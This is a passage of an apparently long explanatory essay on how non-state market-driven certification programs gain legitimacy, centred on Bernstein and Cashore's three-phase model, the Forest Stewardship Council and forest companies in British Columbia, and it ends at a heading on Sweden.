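# How private certification programs gain legitimacy: the three-phase account, tested on forests, fisheries, carbon credits and AI

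## What certification without the state is, and what makes it legitimate

Private certification is a form of regulation that works without law. An organisation with no public authority writes rules for how companies should log a forest, catch fish or run a plantation. Companies that choose to join pay an outside auditor to check them against the rules, and those that pass may label their goods. The pressure to join comes from customers. When a large furniture retailer will buy only labelled timber, its suppliers have a reason to get the label.

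Political scientists call this non-state market-driven (NSMD) certification. Joining is voluntary, but the rules bind every company that joins. Following them costs money and a member can leave at any time, so it needs a reason to stay. A company might stay because membership is profitable, and check each year whether it still is. Or it might come to accept the program as a rightful authority and comply even with decisions it dislikes. In the best-known theory of how these programs succeed, success depends on whether the first kind of support can grow into the second.

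### The founding of the Forest Stewardship Council

*Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (2007), by Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore, sets out the theory. The Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* reprinted it in full in 2011. Their main example is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which they regard as arguably the first complete global program of this kind.

In the 1980s some environmentalists in rich countries wanted a boycott of all tropical timber. Others thought a boycott would backfire because, according to the American page of FSC's *Our History*, boycotts made forest land less valuable. Certification would let buyers identify well-managed tropical timber and keep buying it. But a program for tropical forests alone would have looked unfair because many people also doubted the management of northern forests (Meidinger, Elliott and Oesten 2002, *Social and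 Political Dimensions of Forest Certification*), so the founders made it global.

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. That failure may explain why the FSC found so much support, but the idea was older. The Ukrainian page of FSC's *Our history* dates the first negotiations to 1990, and an early report by IISD, an environmental research institute, describes four years of consultations before the founding assembly met in Toronto in October 1993. Most accounts present the FSC as the answer to the failure at Rio, which is therefore only partly right. Tim Synnott, the FSC's first executive director, is quoted on FSC UK's website as saying that many of the stated reasons for its founding reflect the aims of whoever is stating them.

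When designing the FSC's structure, the founders worried most that business would take over, as many of them thought it had in government-led talks. At first they gave 75% of the votes to a combined chamber of social and environmental members and 25% to an economic chamber. In 1996 the FSC switched to separate environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes. Votes in each chamber are split equally between northern and southern members, so all northern businesses together hold one-sixth of the total. Because these shares are fixed, companies can't win control by joining in large numbers. Governments took part in the early consultations, but the founders didn't let them become members.

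### From the standard to the label

The FSC's procedure, as Meidinger and colleagues described it in 2002, has the parts that most certification programs share.

Certification starts from a standard, the written requirements a company must meet. The FSC began with nine principles and later added a tenth. They require a certified company to conserve biodiversity, and also to respect the customary rights of indigenous peoples and look after the well-being of forest workers. The principles are too broad to specify how many trees a forester must leave beside a stream, so national and regional groups write local versions, which the FSC then approves.

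Certification programs set performance requirements, which specify a result, such as a certain mix of tree species and ages, and management-system requirements, which specify a procedure. Under a management-system requirement, a company must assess its environmental effects, assign responsibilities and plan improvements, but it sets many of the targets itself. The best-known management-system standard is ISO 14001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). All the forest programs combine both kinds of requirement, but in very different proportions. The proportions matter a lot to companies because management-system requirements leave them more discretion.

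Next comes the audit. The company that carries it out, the certifier, is independent of both the FSC and the forest owner. It starts with informal talks about what the owner would probably have to change. The owner then applies, hands over documents and negotiates a price. A team with several kinds of expertise visits the forest and consults local people, and two or three outside specialists review the draft report. The certifier can then

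- issue the certificate;
- issue it on condition that the owner fixes certain faults by a deadline;
- hold it back until the owner has fixed them;
- refuse.

A certificate lasts five years, with annual follow-up audits in between.

The obvious weakness is that the owner pays the certifier. Accreditation, the checking and licensing of the certifiers themselves, is a partial remedy. The FSC accredited certifiers directly. By 2002 it had accredited almost a dozen, and one had temporarily lost its accreditation, so the threat of losing it was credible. But the FSC had a small staff and little money, which limited how closely it could monitor them.

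The last part is tracking. A plank from a certified forest looks like any other plank, so firms that sell certified wood need a chain-of-custody certificate, which shows that they can trace it back through production. About 2,500 firms had one in 2002. Paper is harder to trace because mills mix fibre from many forests, so the FSC decided to allow its label on products with a large enough certified share. The whole scheme depends on tracking, because retailers can't put pressure on anyone unless they can tell certified wood from the rest.

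The certified area was about 30 million hectares in 2002, almost two-thirds of it in Europe. A more recent version of FSC's *Our History* puts it at over 150 million.

### Five features that set it apart

Many other private rules resemble NSMD certification. A company may publish a code of conduct, as Levi Strauss did for its subcontractors' treatment of workers. Eco-labels such as the Nordic Swan help shoppers identify products that meet a set level of environmental quality. Industry bodies write technical standards for fields such as accounting. Bernstein and Cashore list five features that together distinguish NSMD certification from all of these. *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) uses the same five.

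1. The program does not get its authority from a state. Governments may give it money or encouragement, but they don't give it the power to make rules, and it doesn't answer to them. This separates certification from law more than from its private lookalikes. A company code or a technical standard can have this feature too.
2. The program is a standing arena in which people with different interests argue over the rules and revise them. A company writes its code alone, or at least has the last word. Most traditional eco-labels fall short here as well, because they offer a fixed measure for a firm to adopt and no continuing process for governing it.
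3. Its authority comes from the supply chain. Producers, retailers and consumers each decide whether to insist on certified goods. A company code rests on the will of the company's own managers, and a technical standard on agreement among the firms that use it.
4. It tries to change what markets reward. Firms already gain from common accounting rules, so nobody needs a theory of why they follow them. Leaving valuable trees standing is different, since without the program a firm has little reason to do it.
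5. Somebody verifies compliance, and failure has consequences. Many company codes are discretionary even for the companies that sign them.

A program can have some of these features and lack others. Virginia Haufler, in her chapter of the volume by Meidinger and colleagues, notes that some company codes involve outside auditors. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program started to require outside verification in 2005 while the industry kept control of the rules, so it gained the fifth feature but still lacked the second. Bernstein and Cashore say they are describing an ideal type, so it seems fair to treat the features as matters of degree, although the second and the fifth are the most useful for telling a certification program from a company's promise.

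### Why legitimacy matters

A state can fine a company that ignores its rules, and most companies accept its right to do so. International organisations get their authority from the states that consent to them. A certification program has neither advantage. It can withdraw a certificate, but that hurts the company only if buyers care about certification, and a company that dislikes a new rule can give the certificate up.

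Bernstein and Cashore conclude that a program needs political legitimacy, which they define as "the acceptance of shared rule by a community as appropriate and justified". Accepting shared rule takes more than liking the program's current standard. A member has to accept that the program may decide, even when it decides against that member.

A program may not need companies to accept its authority if enough retailers demand its label, because companies will then join out of self-interest. Bernstein and Cashore agree that self-interest brings in the first members. But they argue that companies that join for this reason keep reconsidering their support, and that relying on such support tends to limit a program to a small part of the market, where companies already come close to meeting the standard. That is plausible, but it is partly a prediction. If nearly every buyer demanded the label,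 self-interest alone might keep companies in the program for decades.

### Three types of legitimacy

The terms for sorting these motives came from the study of organisations. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguished three grounds on which people accept an organisation.

A certification program has pragmatic legitimacy when those who accept it do so because it serves their interests. Collins Pine, an Oregon timber company, was one of the FSC's few early supporters. Certification was useful to the company because it wanted to set its practices apart from those of heavily criticised competitors.

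An organisation has moral legitimacy when people judge that it does the right thing, whether or not they benefit. Many other early FSC supporters were small forest owners willing to put environmental values ahead of profit. Such an owner might join even if the label never raised the price of their logs.

Cognitive legitimacy goes deeper, because people take the organisation so much for granted that they hardly see an alternative. A sawmill manager, for example, might renew the FSC certificate the way she renews the fire insurance, without ever wondering whether the mill could do without it. Bernstein and Cashore report that many firms in Europe and North America had started to justify certification as an ingrained business practice. This is a step towards cognitive legitimacy but falls short of it, because firms would have no need to justify certification if doing without it were unthinkable.

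Political legitimacy does not match any one of the three. It requires more than usefulness, because it has to last through decisions that hurt members. But it rarely becomes automatic, because members keep arguing about whether the program deserves their support.

Cashore applied these types to certification in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), which examines the conditions under which a program without state authority can gain the power to make policy. Cashore, Auld and Newsom reported the fieldwork in *Governing through markets* (2004), comparing British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden, where the FSC competed for acceptance with programs set up by industry and landowners.

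### Two logics of action

Suchman's types describe the reasons for acceptance at a given moment. To explain how those reasons might change, Bernstein and Cashore drew on a distinction that March and Olsen's *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (1998) had applied to relations between states.

Under a logic of consequences, people choose by comparing expected results. Suppose certification would cost a sawmill $50,000 a year and bring in $40,000 through better prices, so the mill stays out. Then a retailer whose orders are worth $30,000 a year in profit insists on the label, and the mill joins. If the retailer stops requiring the label, the mill leaves.

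Under a logic of appropriateness, people ask what kind of actor they are, what situation they are in, and what someone like them ought to do in it. The owner of the same mill thinks of it as a responsible forestry business. Such businesses certify their wood, so the mill joins without anyone calculating the $10,000 loss.

March and Olsen think most real decisions involve both calculating gains and following rules, and they describe four ways the two might be related. In one, people join an arrangement for what they can get out of it, then develop habits and a sense of identity from taking part, until the rules guide them more than calculation does. Bernstein and Cashore expect something very close to this from companies in a certification program.

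March and Olsen also list the alternative that rules may be just a shortcut for calculating consequences. A mill that stops reviewing its membership every year may have found that the review costs more than it saves. Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, made the related complaint that the two logics overlap a great deal, and that it is hard to say whether they are theories, ideal types or only ways of looking at things.

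A renewed certificate doesn't show whether a company accepts the program's authority or has only calculated that membership benefits it. Bernstein and Cashore admit that these motives become hard to distinguish as a program grows. Better evidence comes from times of strain, such as when the price advantage disappears or members vote for a rule that costs some companies a lot. A company that has only been calculating should then reconsider its membership and perhaps leave, while one that accepts the program's authority should comply and oppose the rule from inside its chamber. This test is imperfect, since a company may also stay and comply because leaving would cost more.

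In 2007, Bernstein and Cashore added to these ideas by arranging them in a sequence of three phases: initiation, building support and political legitimacy. Appropriateness counts for more as a program moves through the phases. They built the framework from more than 230 interviews and 21 country-level analyses, most of them about forestry, and did not try to test it. They had no cases of the third phase because, in their judgement, no program had yet reached it.

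## The three phases: initiation, building support, political legitimacy

The first two phases have more evidence behind them than the third. In *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, Bernstein and Cashore (2007) generalised initiation and building support from programs they had observed. They drew on their forestry research and on interviews and documents about programs in fields such as coffee, clothing and tourism. No program had reached political legitimacy, so their account of its conditions is a prediction based on other scholars' theories of how opponents come to accept a common procedure.

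### Initiation

The first phase, initiation, lasts from a program's launch until campaigners start to target firms that haven't joined. Hardly any buyers ask for certified goods yet. A firm joins only if it expects the benefits, now or later, to exceed the cost of meeting the standard, and most don't. The exceptions are firms that already meet the standard or come close. They have to change little, and they gain outside confirmation that they do better than their competitors.

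Ownership and finances also matter. A privately held company with little debt can wait years for certification to pay off. A company with a brand as famous as Nike's has more freedom than most in weighing the costs. Managers may also expect certification to cut waste, improve relations with local people, or prepare the firm for an upcoming law.

Some firms join because of their managers' values. The first supporters of Fair Trade coffee, for example, were mostly small cafés that told their educated customers they cared about growers in poor countries. Bernstein and Cashore still explain this mainly by the logic of consequences, because such a firm is pursuing its own values as effectively as it can, and they give the logic of appropriateness only a secondary part. This classification is a bit too convenient, because if pursuing any value at all counts as calculation, almost no early member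 could be evidence against the claim that calculation dominates the first phase.

Campaign groups also calculate whether to back a program. They back it if they think its rules will reduce the damage they campaign against and if backing it serves their interests as organisations.

The result is a niche market with a small community around it. The firms and campaigners in it benefit from the same program and share some values, so they begin to trust each other and to see themselves as allies against an industry full of bad practice. Bernstein and Cashore think this trust matters later because a wider community begins with it.

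But the niche does little about the original problem, since it contains few firms and those few were already behaving well. Cashore's lecture slides, *Sustainable Businesses in the Global Era*, call these firms "low hanging fruit" and describe two opposite lessons that people draw from them. Environmental strategists see that firms can meet the standard and want to make it stricter. Evaluators see that very little has changed in practice, for example in Sweden, South Africa and Canada's boreal forest. A stricter standard would address the evaluators' concern, but it would also make joining more expensive for every firm still outside.

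### Building support

In Bernstein and Cashore's 2007 model, the second phase begins with boycotts and public shaming, though this boundary is partly a convention. They acknowledge in a note that campaigners sometimes target firms while a program is still emerging, and Levin and colleagues' summary of the model two years later put shamed and boycotted firms in the first phase. The 2007 boundary is more useful because it separates firms that joined on their own initiative from those that joined under pressure.

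The program now needs the firms that rejected the standard, which make up most of the industry. Some found it too expensive. Others feared losing control to campaigners who, in their view, knew little about how markets work. Unless demand for the label grows, the program can attract these firms only by easing the standard. Campaign groups will resist that because the early members have just shown that firms can meet the current standard.

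To illustrate the difficulty, suppose ten firms fall short of a standard, the first by 1 unit, the second by 2, and so on up to 10. Each unit of improvement costs a firm $1, the label is worth $3 to each firm, and a firm joins if the cost of meeting the standard is no higher than the label's value. The firms that are 1, 2 and 3 units short join, and together they improve by 6 units. The other seven stay out.

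Suppose the program eases its standard by 3 units. The three nearest firms now meet it without doing anything. The next three have 1, 2 and 3 units to go, so they join. Membership has doubled, but the standard still obliges its members to make only 6 units of improvement. (If the early members keep up what they did under the old standard the total is 12, but nothing requires them to.)

Campaigners would rather tighten the standard, say by 2 units. The nearest firm is then 3 units short and still joins, but the next is 4 units short and doesn't. The program then has one member, which improves by 3 units.

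Campaigners can instead keep the standard as it is and make it more expensive for firms to stay out. If a boycott would cost each outsider $3 in lost orders, joining is worth $6. Six firms then join and improve by 21 units.

| Invented case | Value of joining | Firms that join | Units of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original standard | $3 | 3 | 6 |
| Standard eased by 3 units | $3 | 6 | 6 |
| Standard tightened by 2 units | $3 | 1 | 3 |
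| Original standard plus campaigns | $6 | 6 | 21 |

Easing the standard looks useless here partly because the firms are evenly spaced. If all ten were 5 units short of the standard, none would join at $3, but easing it by 2 units would get them all to join and produce 30 units of improvement. So whether an easier standard is a sell-out or a sensible trade depends on how far the firms are from meeting the original one, and people in a real industry can disagree about that in good faith.

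If the firms in the example only weighed costs and benefits, joining would have to be worth $10 for all ten to accept the original standard. Bernstein and Cashore doubt that markets will supply that much. In the programs they studied, demand and price premiums grew slowly because producers were numerous and scattered and customers knew little about the labels. Even if buyers of half of an industry's output suddenly insisted on certification, the other half would still take uncertified goods, and certified firms with high costs would be tempted to cheat or leave.

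The program's supporters also disagree about whether it should grow. A firm that joined because it could easily meet the standard may prefer a label that its competitors don't have. It gains from expansion only if the disadvantage of having higher costs than its competitors outweighs the benefit of an exclusive label. Firms that joined out of conviction want every firm to join. Campaign groups that helped create the program want to keep its standard or raise it. Groups that never supported it are freer to attack it, and they can point to each unpopular company that gets a certificate.

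In all the sectors that Bernstein and Cashore looked at, firms that only had to give preference to certified goods when buying were much more likely to support a program than firms that had to change how they worked. A campaign against "dirty gold", for example, got a much better response from the American apparel industry than from the mining companies that supplied it. This is why campaigners spend much of the second phase on retailers, who can demand a great deal from their suppliers while changing little about how they work themselves.

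Targeted companies usually begin by defending what they already do. Most forest companies in Europe and North America responded to the FSC by saying that public policy was wholly adequate. Nike defended its suppliers' factories, and Starbucks and Peet's called their coffee buying responsible. If that defense fails, an industry association often founds its own initiative, which typically asks for smaller changes and gives outsiders little say. A retailer under pressure can then choose between labels. A firm that is 8 units short of the campaigners' standard may need only a rival program with an easier standard.

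### What might break the dilemma

Bernstein and Cashore found competing programs becoming more alike, or alternately moving apart and together, and they don't think calculation alone can explain this. If everyone acted only on calculation, one would expect the programs to drift apart, with easy standards for most firms, strict ones for a few, and two hostile camps. They found some of this too.

Part of their explanation is that certification fit norms accepted well beyond any one industry. By the 1990s governments broadly agreed that environmental protection could work through open markets, and that people should take part in decisions that affect them. Both ideas are in the 1992 Rio Declaration. State sovereignty, which had often stalled treaties, was less of an obstacle to certification because the programs bind firms rather than states. These norms made certification respectable, but they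 also limited which programs could be seen as respectable. The Fair Labor Association, an anti-sweatshop program whose founders included clothing companies and the Clinton administration, at first left social groups and institutional buyers feeling excluded. That was one reason for the creation of a competitor, the Workers Rights Consortium.

Dingwerth and Pattberg (2009), in *World Politics and Organizational Fields*, give a compatible account of private rule-making on sustainability. From the early 1990s, the organisations involved increasingly interacted and came to share core norms, which helped the whole field gain acceptance. On this view, a new program inherits some credibility if it resembles the existing ones.

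That gives rival programs a reason to imitate. The Fair Labor Association began without mandatory standards or independent checks, and introduced compulsory outside audits once it had to compete with the Workers Rights Consortium. In American forestry, the industry association first gave its program an outside advisory committee. When that didn't satisfy the market, it gave the program an independent board with control over the rules. An international roundtable of forest companies publicly adopted nearly all of the FSC's principles and criteria. Environmental groups were still unhappy, so the companies sought agreement with them in a new forum, the Forest Dialogue.

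Bernstein and Cashore interpret such copying as both an attempt by the rival to look legitimate and a confirmation that the original program is the benchmark. Both points seem right, but neither requires anyone in the rival program to have changed their mind. A purely calculating industry association would also add an independent board if its customers expected one. A rival can also copy a board and an audit while keeping its actual requirements easier, so similar procedures are weak evidence of similar standards.

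Learning is more likely to involve a real change of mind. As supporters of competing programs argued in public, campaigners found out how the industry worked, including production details previously unavailable to outsiders. Industry programs also recruited business-friendly environmental groups to gain credibility, and these groups passed information to mainstream activists. This exchange of information made it harder for anyone to get away with false claims.

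Forestry has the clearest examples. Most leading environmental groups at first opposed certifying timber from plantations or old-growth forests. After long discussions, activists accepted that fast-growing plantations could reduce the demand for wood from elsewhere, and the FSC accepted responsible harvesting in old growth. The same discussions produced the idea of "high conservation value" forestry, a term all sides now use.

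Learning would change the numbers in the invented industry. If certified firms share what they know and the cost of a unit of improvement falls to 50 cents, while the label is still worth $3, six firms join under the original standard and improve by 21 units. That is the same result as the boycott, without the hostility. Campaigners may also learn that an expensive requirement does nothing for the forest, and drop it without giving up anything they care about. But learning is hard to tell from giving in, because a campaign group that comes to accept logging in old-growth forest may have better information or may just be tired of losing.

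In his slides, Cashore proposes another solution, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. It draws on the "California effect", David Vogel's name for what happens when firms under strict regulation want similar rules for their less regulated competitors. A forest company in a strictly regulated country could support a demanding global standard for that reason. Firms in rich countries also gain if certification helps to keep illegally logged timber off the market. A study by the American industry association estimated that lumber prices would rise by 15% without that timber. Campaigners and companies could therefore form a coalition while wanting different things. The strategy is sensible, but it relies heavily on self-interest, which Bernstein and Cashore say can't take a program all the way to political legitimacy.

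### Political legitimacy

In the third phase, nearly everyone with a stake in the industry accepts the program's authority to govern it, including firms that dislike the current standard and campaigners who think it too weak. Bernstein and Cashore don't specify what form this governance must take. It might be one program for the whole sector, a network of programs with shared norms, or a common set of minimum standards.

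In *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, Bernstein (2011) explains that acceptance means members are willing to substitute the institution's decision for their own judgement of the case. If they reconsider their support after every ruling, the institution has no meaningful authority, however many members it has.

Suppose a certification program votes to double the width of the strip of trees that loggers must leave along streams. A sawmill company whose support is purely pragmatic will quit the program if the wider strip costs more than the certificate is worth. If the program has cognitive legitimacy, the company's managers never think of quitting. If it has political legitimacy, they say the rule is foolish but follow it anyway, because they accept that the program was entitled to decide. They can explain why they accept this: the company had a vote, the other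 side presented evidence, and a decision last year went the company's way. If those reasons stop being true, the company can withdraw its acceptance.

The company still wants to make money, and at the next assembly it will push for a narrower strip. But it is no longer deciding whether to have a certificate at all, only how to get a better rule out of the program. Campaign groups change in the same way. Their support used to depend on a particular standard, and now they treat the program as the proper place to fight over standards. The third phase can therefore involve as much conflict as the second.

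It would also end the dilemma. When almost every firm in the legitimate market is a member, the program can tighten its standard because few competitors are left outside to undercut members. Black markets would remain, as they do under government regulation. With all ten invented firms as members, the original standard yields 55 units of improvement, and tightening it by 2 units raises the total to 75, whereas the same step at the start drove away two of the three members.

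Bernstein and Cashore take one set of conditions for reaching political legitimacy from research on advocacy coalitions, which are alliances of officials, interest groups and experts who share core beliefs about a policy. Opposing coalitions sometimes learn from each other without giving up those beliefs, and a forum where each side's experts present their evidence and answer criticism helps them do so. Bernstein and Cashore also cite Leach and Sabatier's study of collaborative policymaking, which found its strongest statistical links among trust, fair procedure and agreement that the process was legitimate. These are only associations, so trust may make a process seem fair, or a fair process may create trust.

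They take the rest from Thomas Risse's work on argument in world politics, which builds on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People can persuade each other if they see the world in similar enough ways and are open to changing their minds. They must also not rely on rank, coercion or private information. These conditions are hard to meet for a timber company and the group that organised a boycott against it.

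Bernstein and Cashore draw their advice from these two literatures. A program should set up exchanges of expert information, databases of members' experience, and agreed best practices. It should also make its weaker participants feel that the decisions are partly theirs. This depends less on formal procedures than on whether small producers, or groups from poor countries, have a reasonable chance of changing an outcome. A vote in a chamber does little for an organisation that can't afford to attend the meeting or can't read a long technical draft in a foreign language.

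Ideas of fairness will also vary. Bernstein notes that many civil society organisations highly value participation, openness and equity, while businesses may care more about efficiency and fair competition. He also notes that no fixed mixture of these produces legitimacy everywhere. These aims can also conflict. *Transnational private governance between the logics of empowerment and control* (Auld, Renckens and Cashore, 2015) distinguishes programs that focus on strict, enforceable rules from those that focus on including people whom the global economy has left out. A program that needs both has a problem, because strict rules with costly audits are easiest for large firms to follow.

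The theory has a more basic difficulty, which Bernstein and Cashore state themselves: its reasoning is circular. Risse found that open argument plays a leading part mainly where norms are already well established. Participants have to see a program as legitimate before they will stop bargaining and start listening, but open argument was supposed to help make it legitimate.

They reply that the process is gradual. Real deliberation comes late, and until then people learn from more limited and guarded exchanges. Early forums are worth designing well even if participants at first only use them to bargain. This makes the account less circular, but it doesn't explain what keeps distrustful opponents in the talks during the early years. The most likely explanation is market pressure. A company stays because its customers want a label, and it may learn something while it is there. If so, the third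 phase depends on the program keeping up commercial pressure for long enough. If a program loses its main buyers too early, it may never become clear whether its members would have come to accept its authority.

### Possible futures

Bernstein and Cashore describe three possible outcomes of the second phase. Public attention and the confusion of competing labels may push governments to regulate the problem themselves. They think this unlikely at the global level, where the obstacles that first blocked agreement remain. A program may instead stay in the second phase permanently, with some local successes, periods of temporary convergence, and little progress on the global problem. Mistrust can be enough to keep it there, as can disagreements among campaign groups or with indigenous communities about how the program should govern. Finally, a program may reach the third phase, political legitimacy.

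Graeme Auld and colleagues later drew finer distinctions. Their chapter of 2009, *The emergence of non-state market-driven (NSMD) global environmental governance*, compares programs across sectors, and Levin and colleagues list the five futures it identifies:

1. The program gains full political legitimacy.
2. It stays strict but serves only a niche or a small market.
3. It becomes established as a weak system.
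4. It turns into a hybrid of private and government authority.
5. Governments step in and regulate the problem.

The weak system is the most useful addition because it can be mistaken for success. In the invented industry, easing the standard by 7 units brings in all ten firms at a label value of $3. The total improvement is 6 units, the same as the strict standard achieved with three members. The certified share of the industry would be 100% under the weak standard and 30% under the strict one, but the forest would be in the same state. We therefore can't use membership figures alone to distinguish a program in the third phase from one that requires very little.

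Hybrids matter because if a law starts to require or reward a certificate, firms have a new motive for keeping it, and their continued participation is weaker evidence of what they think of the program. Levin and colleagues add a related possibility, which they call symbiotic, where a private program covers side effects that a public agreement neglects and gains some of that agreement's legitimacy without replacing the agreement.

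### Markers for placing a program

These outcomes are easy to confuse in practice, partly because researchers bring different assumptions to them. In a later review, Grabs, Auld and Cashore found that scholars with the same evidence reach very different conclusions about what private governance can do. They trace the disagreement to five logics, among them calculated strategic behaviour and learning. A scholar who assumes calculation will see a rival's new independent board as marketing, while one who assumes learning will see it as a sign that the rival has changed its views.

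It helps to decide what would count as evidence before looking at a case. Bernstein and Cashore's descriptions of the phases imply the following markers, though they don't provide a checklist.

| | Initiation | Building support | Political legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A few firms already at or near the standard | Also firms that buyers or campaigners pushed to join | Nearly all firms in the market, including some far from the standard when they joined |
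| Campaign groups | Support the program for its rules | Target outsiders, and resist easier rules | Stay after losing an argument over the rules |
| Rivals | None, or none that buyers take seriously | Compete for the same buyers, and often copy the original | Gone, or working under shared rules |
| A stricter rule | Would keep most firms out | Risks sending members to a rival or out of certification | Binds members without costing them business to outsiders |
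| What firms argue about | Whether to join | Which program to join, and how strict it should be | What the program should decide next |

A program may show markers from two columns of the table at once, or be further along in one country than in another. The table also doesn't show why members stay, which is what distinguishes the third phase from a very successful second phase.

Bernstein accepts public statements, the conduct of the main actors and interviews as evidence of a community's norms, but treats interviews as only indicative, because it is hard to say who belongs to the community and harder to survey all of it. Interviews are also of limited use because a firm that has paid for a certificate has good reason to say it believes in the program.

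How a firm behaves when membership stops being profitable or a ruling goes against it is more informative, provided the firm isn't staying only because leaving would be even worse for it. To check this, one can look at whether the firm stays when a rival label has easier rules and its customers would accept that label just as readily. A firm guided only by self-interest should switch. If it instead stays, complies with the ruling and contests it from within the program, that is about the best evidence of political legitimacy one can hope to find.

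A firm's reason for leaving matters too. A firm that leaves the first time a decision costs it money was probably weighing costs and benefits all along. But a firm might also leave because it thinks the program broke its own procedures, a complaint that only makes sense if the firm expected those procedures to be binding. Campaign groups should face the same test, although they have no products to sell or certificate to lose. They can still withdraw their public support, and the time to watch for this is after they lose a vote on a rule they care about.

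## Forest companies in British Columbia, Sweden and Germany

In their 2004 book *Governing through markets*, Cashore and colleagues asked why forest companies and landowners accepted the FSC in some places and fought it in others. The FSC had a rival in all five regions they compared, so besides accepting or refusing the FSC, a company could support the rival or change sides later.

Auld and Newsom already knew some of the cases well. *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom 2003) cites Auld's thesis on British Columbia, the United Kingdom and the American Pacific coast, and Newsom's on British Columbia, Germany and the American Southeast. The book's evidence came from interviews and documents. Cashore and his co-authors adapted Suchman's types of legitimacy to classify the support they found, so backing the FSC to keep a customer counts as a different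 kind of support from backing it out of conviction.

### Winning over the other side

Cashore set out the approach in his chapter of the volume by Meidinger and colleagues. Each program has a core audience that shares its values, and the hard part is winning support from anyone else. The FSC's core audience is environmental and social groups, while its rivals rely on forest companies and landowners.

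The FSC's supporters mostly tried to change what companies stood to gain or lose. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, list market access and higher prices as the rewards, and boycotts and campaigns against named companies as the penalties. Lawson and Cashore, in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, report that the FSC also made some of its principles more acceptable to industry. It couldn't go far, though, because the label's value depended largely on the support of environmental groups.

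According to the book, how well such strategies work in a region depends on three groups of factors. One is the region's place in the world economy. Campaigners can pressure an exporter through its foreign customers, even if the public at home supports the company.

The structure of the forest sector also matters. A few large companies make good targets for shaming, and they can spread the cost of an audit over a huge area. Nobody can shame thousands of small owners one by one, and a strong owners' association can organise their resistance.

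The remaining factors concern the history of forestry as a public issue. When the government has failed to settle a long conflict over logging, campaigners are well organised and companies need to repair their reputations. Owners who have always settled matters directly with forest officials tend to see no problem that certification would solve.

Cashore and his co-authors derived seven hypotheses about these factors from the cases themselves, so it isn't surprising that the cases fit. Finland came closer to a real test. *Revising Theories of Nonstate Market-Driven (NSMD) Governance* (Cashore, Egan and colleagues, 2007) found that the FSC never gained significant support there, unlike in Sweden, and that the commercial forest sector created its own program. The paper added two factors to the theory to explain this. The first was that buyers found Finnish paper hard to replace, which gave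 its makers more freedom to resist the FSC. The second was whether the FSC's supporters wanted to change forestry in the country itself or mainly to use the program to influence forestry elsewhere. Both additions make sense, but they were made to explain Finland, so the theory needs to be tested on another country before anyone can say how well it predicts.

### British Columbia, 1993 to 2005

British Columbia was highly exposed to pressure over its forests. Forest covers 62% of the province, according to ODI, and the government owns most of it. In the late 1990s the industry produced almost half of the province's manufacturing shipments, and Canada exported more forest products than any other country. Burda, Gale and M'Gonigle, in *Ecoforestry versus the State(us) Quo*, trace the campaigns to save the "last places left" back to the mid-1980s.

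In the summer of 1993, protesters blockaded the logging operations of MacMillan Bloedel, British Columbia's largest forest company. The FSC held its founding assembly that autumn. The Canadian industry rejected the FSC and instead put about $2 million into a standard that the Canadian Standards Association (CSA) developed between 1993 and 1997. Elliott's *Forest certification* (2000) calls the standard a management-systems approach. Most environmental groups refused to take part.

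Meanwhile, the provincial government tightened the law with a Forest Practices Code in 1995, which the industry estimated cost companies about $1 billion a year. Companies could now answer critics by pointing to strict regulation, and for a while this worked. In mid-1997, Toronto's *Globe and Mail* reported that Greenpeace was losing support in its fight against the province's logging practices (Elliott and Schlaepfer, in Meidinger et al.).

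Greenpeace responded by bypassing the provincial government and lobbying the companies' customers in Europe and the United States. In November 1997 the British retailer B&Q announced that it was cancelling an order from MacMillan Bloedel. B&Q's reason was that the company had made too little progress towards better forestry and FSC certification. MacMillan Bloedel's new chief executive, Tom Stephens, arrived the same month and started a review of its forest policy. In June 1998 the company announced that it would conserve more old-growth forest, replace clearcutting, and aim to meet the standards of every existing certification program.

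Elliott and Schlaepfer call this a "fast track" and explain why it was fast. Traders normally stand between a retailer and a logging company. Many of their customers don't care about forests, which dilutes pressure from those who do, and the retailer may not even know who its supplier is. B&Q and some German magazine publishers traced their suppliers and visited the most controversial ones. It also helped that campaigners had picked a single big company, because its competitors had every reason to keep quiet, even if they logged the same way. Certification gave B&Q's staff, who weren't forestry experts, something definite to ask for.

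The company had other reasons to change, including the Asian financial crisis, new management and higher logging costs under the code. Elliott and Schlaepfer accept that these had an effect, but note that the companies said they were changing because of the market.

MacMillan Bloedel had still not chosen the FSC over its rivals. By May 1999 part of its land had a CSA certificate, which an environmental group dismissed as "greenwash". That month two executives spoke for the province's forest companies before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources and Government Operations. The year on the committee's transcript, *Evidence* (1990), is a misprint.

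Ken Higginbotham of Canfor told the committee that companies in western Canada had long resisted the FSC, largely because of how it was made up and governed. They had now "come around to a belief" that if customers and others found this system credible, they would "attempt to go there". Paul Perkins of Weyerhaeuser Canada, which later took over MacMillan Bloedel, was less receptive, saying companies couldn't let their access to customers depend on a scheme "controlled by someone who believes we should go out of business".

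The companies in British Columbia also couldn't yet know what they were agreeing to, because the FSC had no standard for the province. The pressure on them grew later in 1999, when Home Depot, the American retailer, committed to buying FSC-certified wood. But a 2000 table from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, still lists no FSC standard for British Columbia, though it lists them for Sweden, Germany and the Canadian Maritimes. FSC (2001) reported in September 2001 that the British Columbia standard's final draft and endorsement were still to come.

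The book *Setting the Standard* describes the negotiations as long and difficult. West Coast Environmental Law, a group of environmental lawyers, pressed for strong and measurable rules, arguing that the FSC's whole purpose was to do forestry differently. The FSC accredited the standard in October 2005, according to FSC Canada's *Forest Stewardship Council Regional Certification Standards for British Columbia* (2005). Companies therefore had six years to argue about the rules after Higginbotham said in 1999 that they would try to join.

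By 2002, Cashore reported considerable company support for the FSC in British Columbia. Just across the American border, almost all the big companies continued to support their own industry's program.

### Sweden's industrial companies change sides

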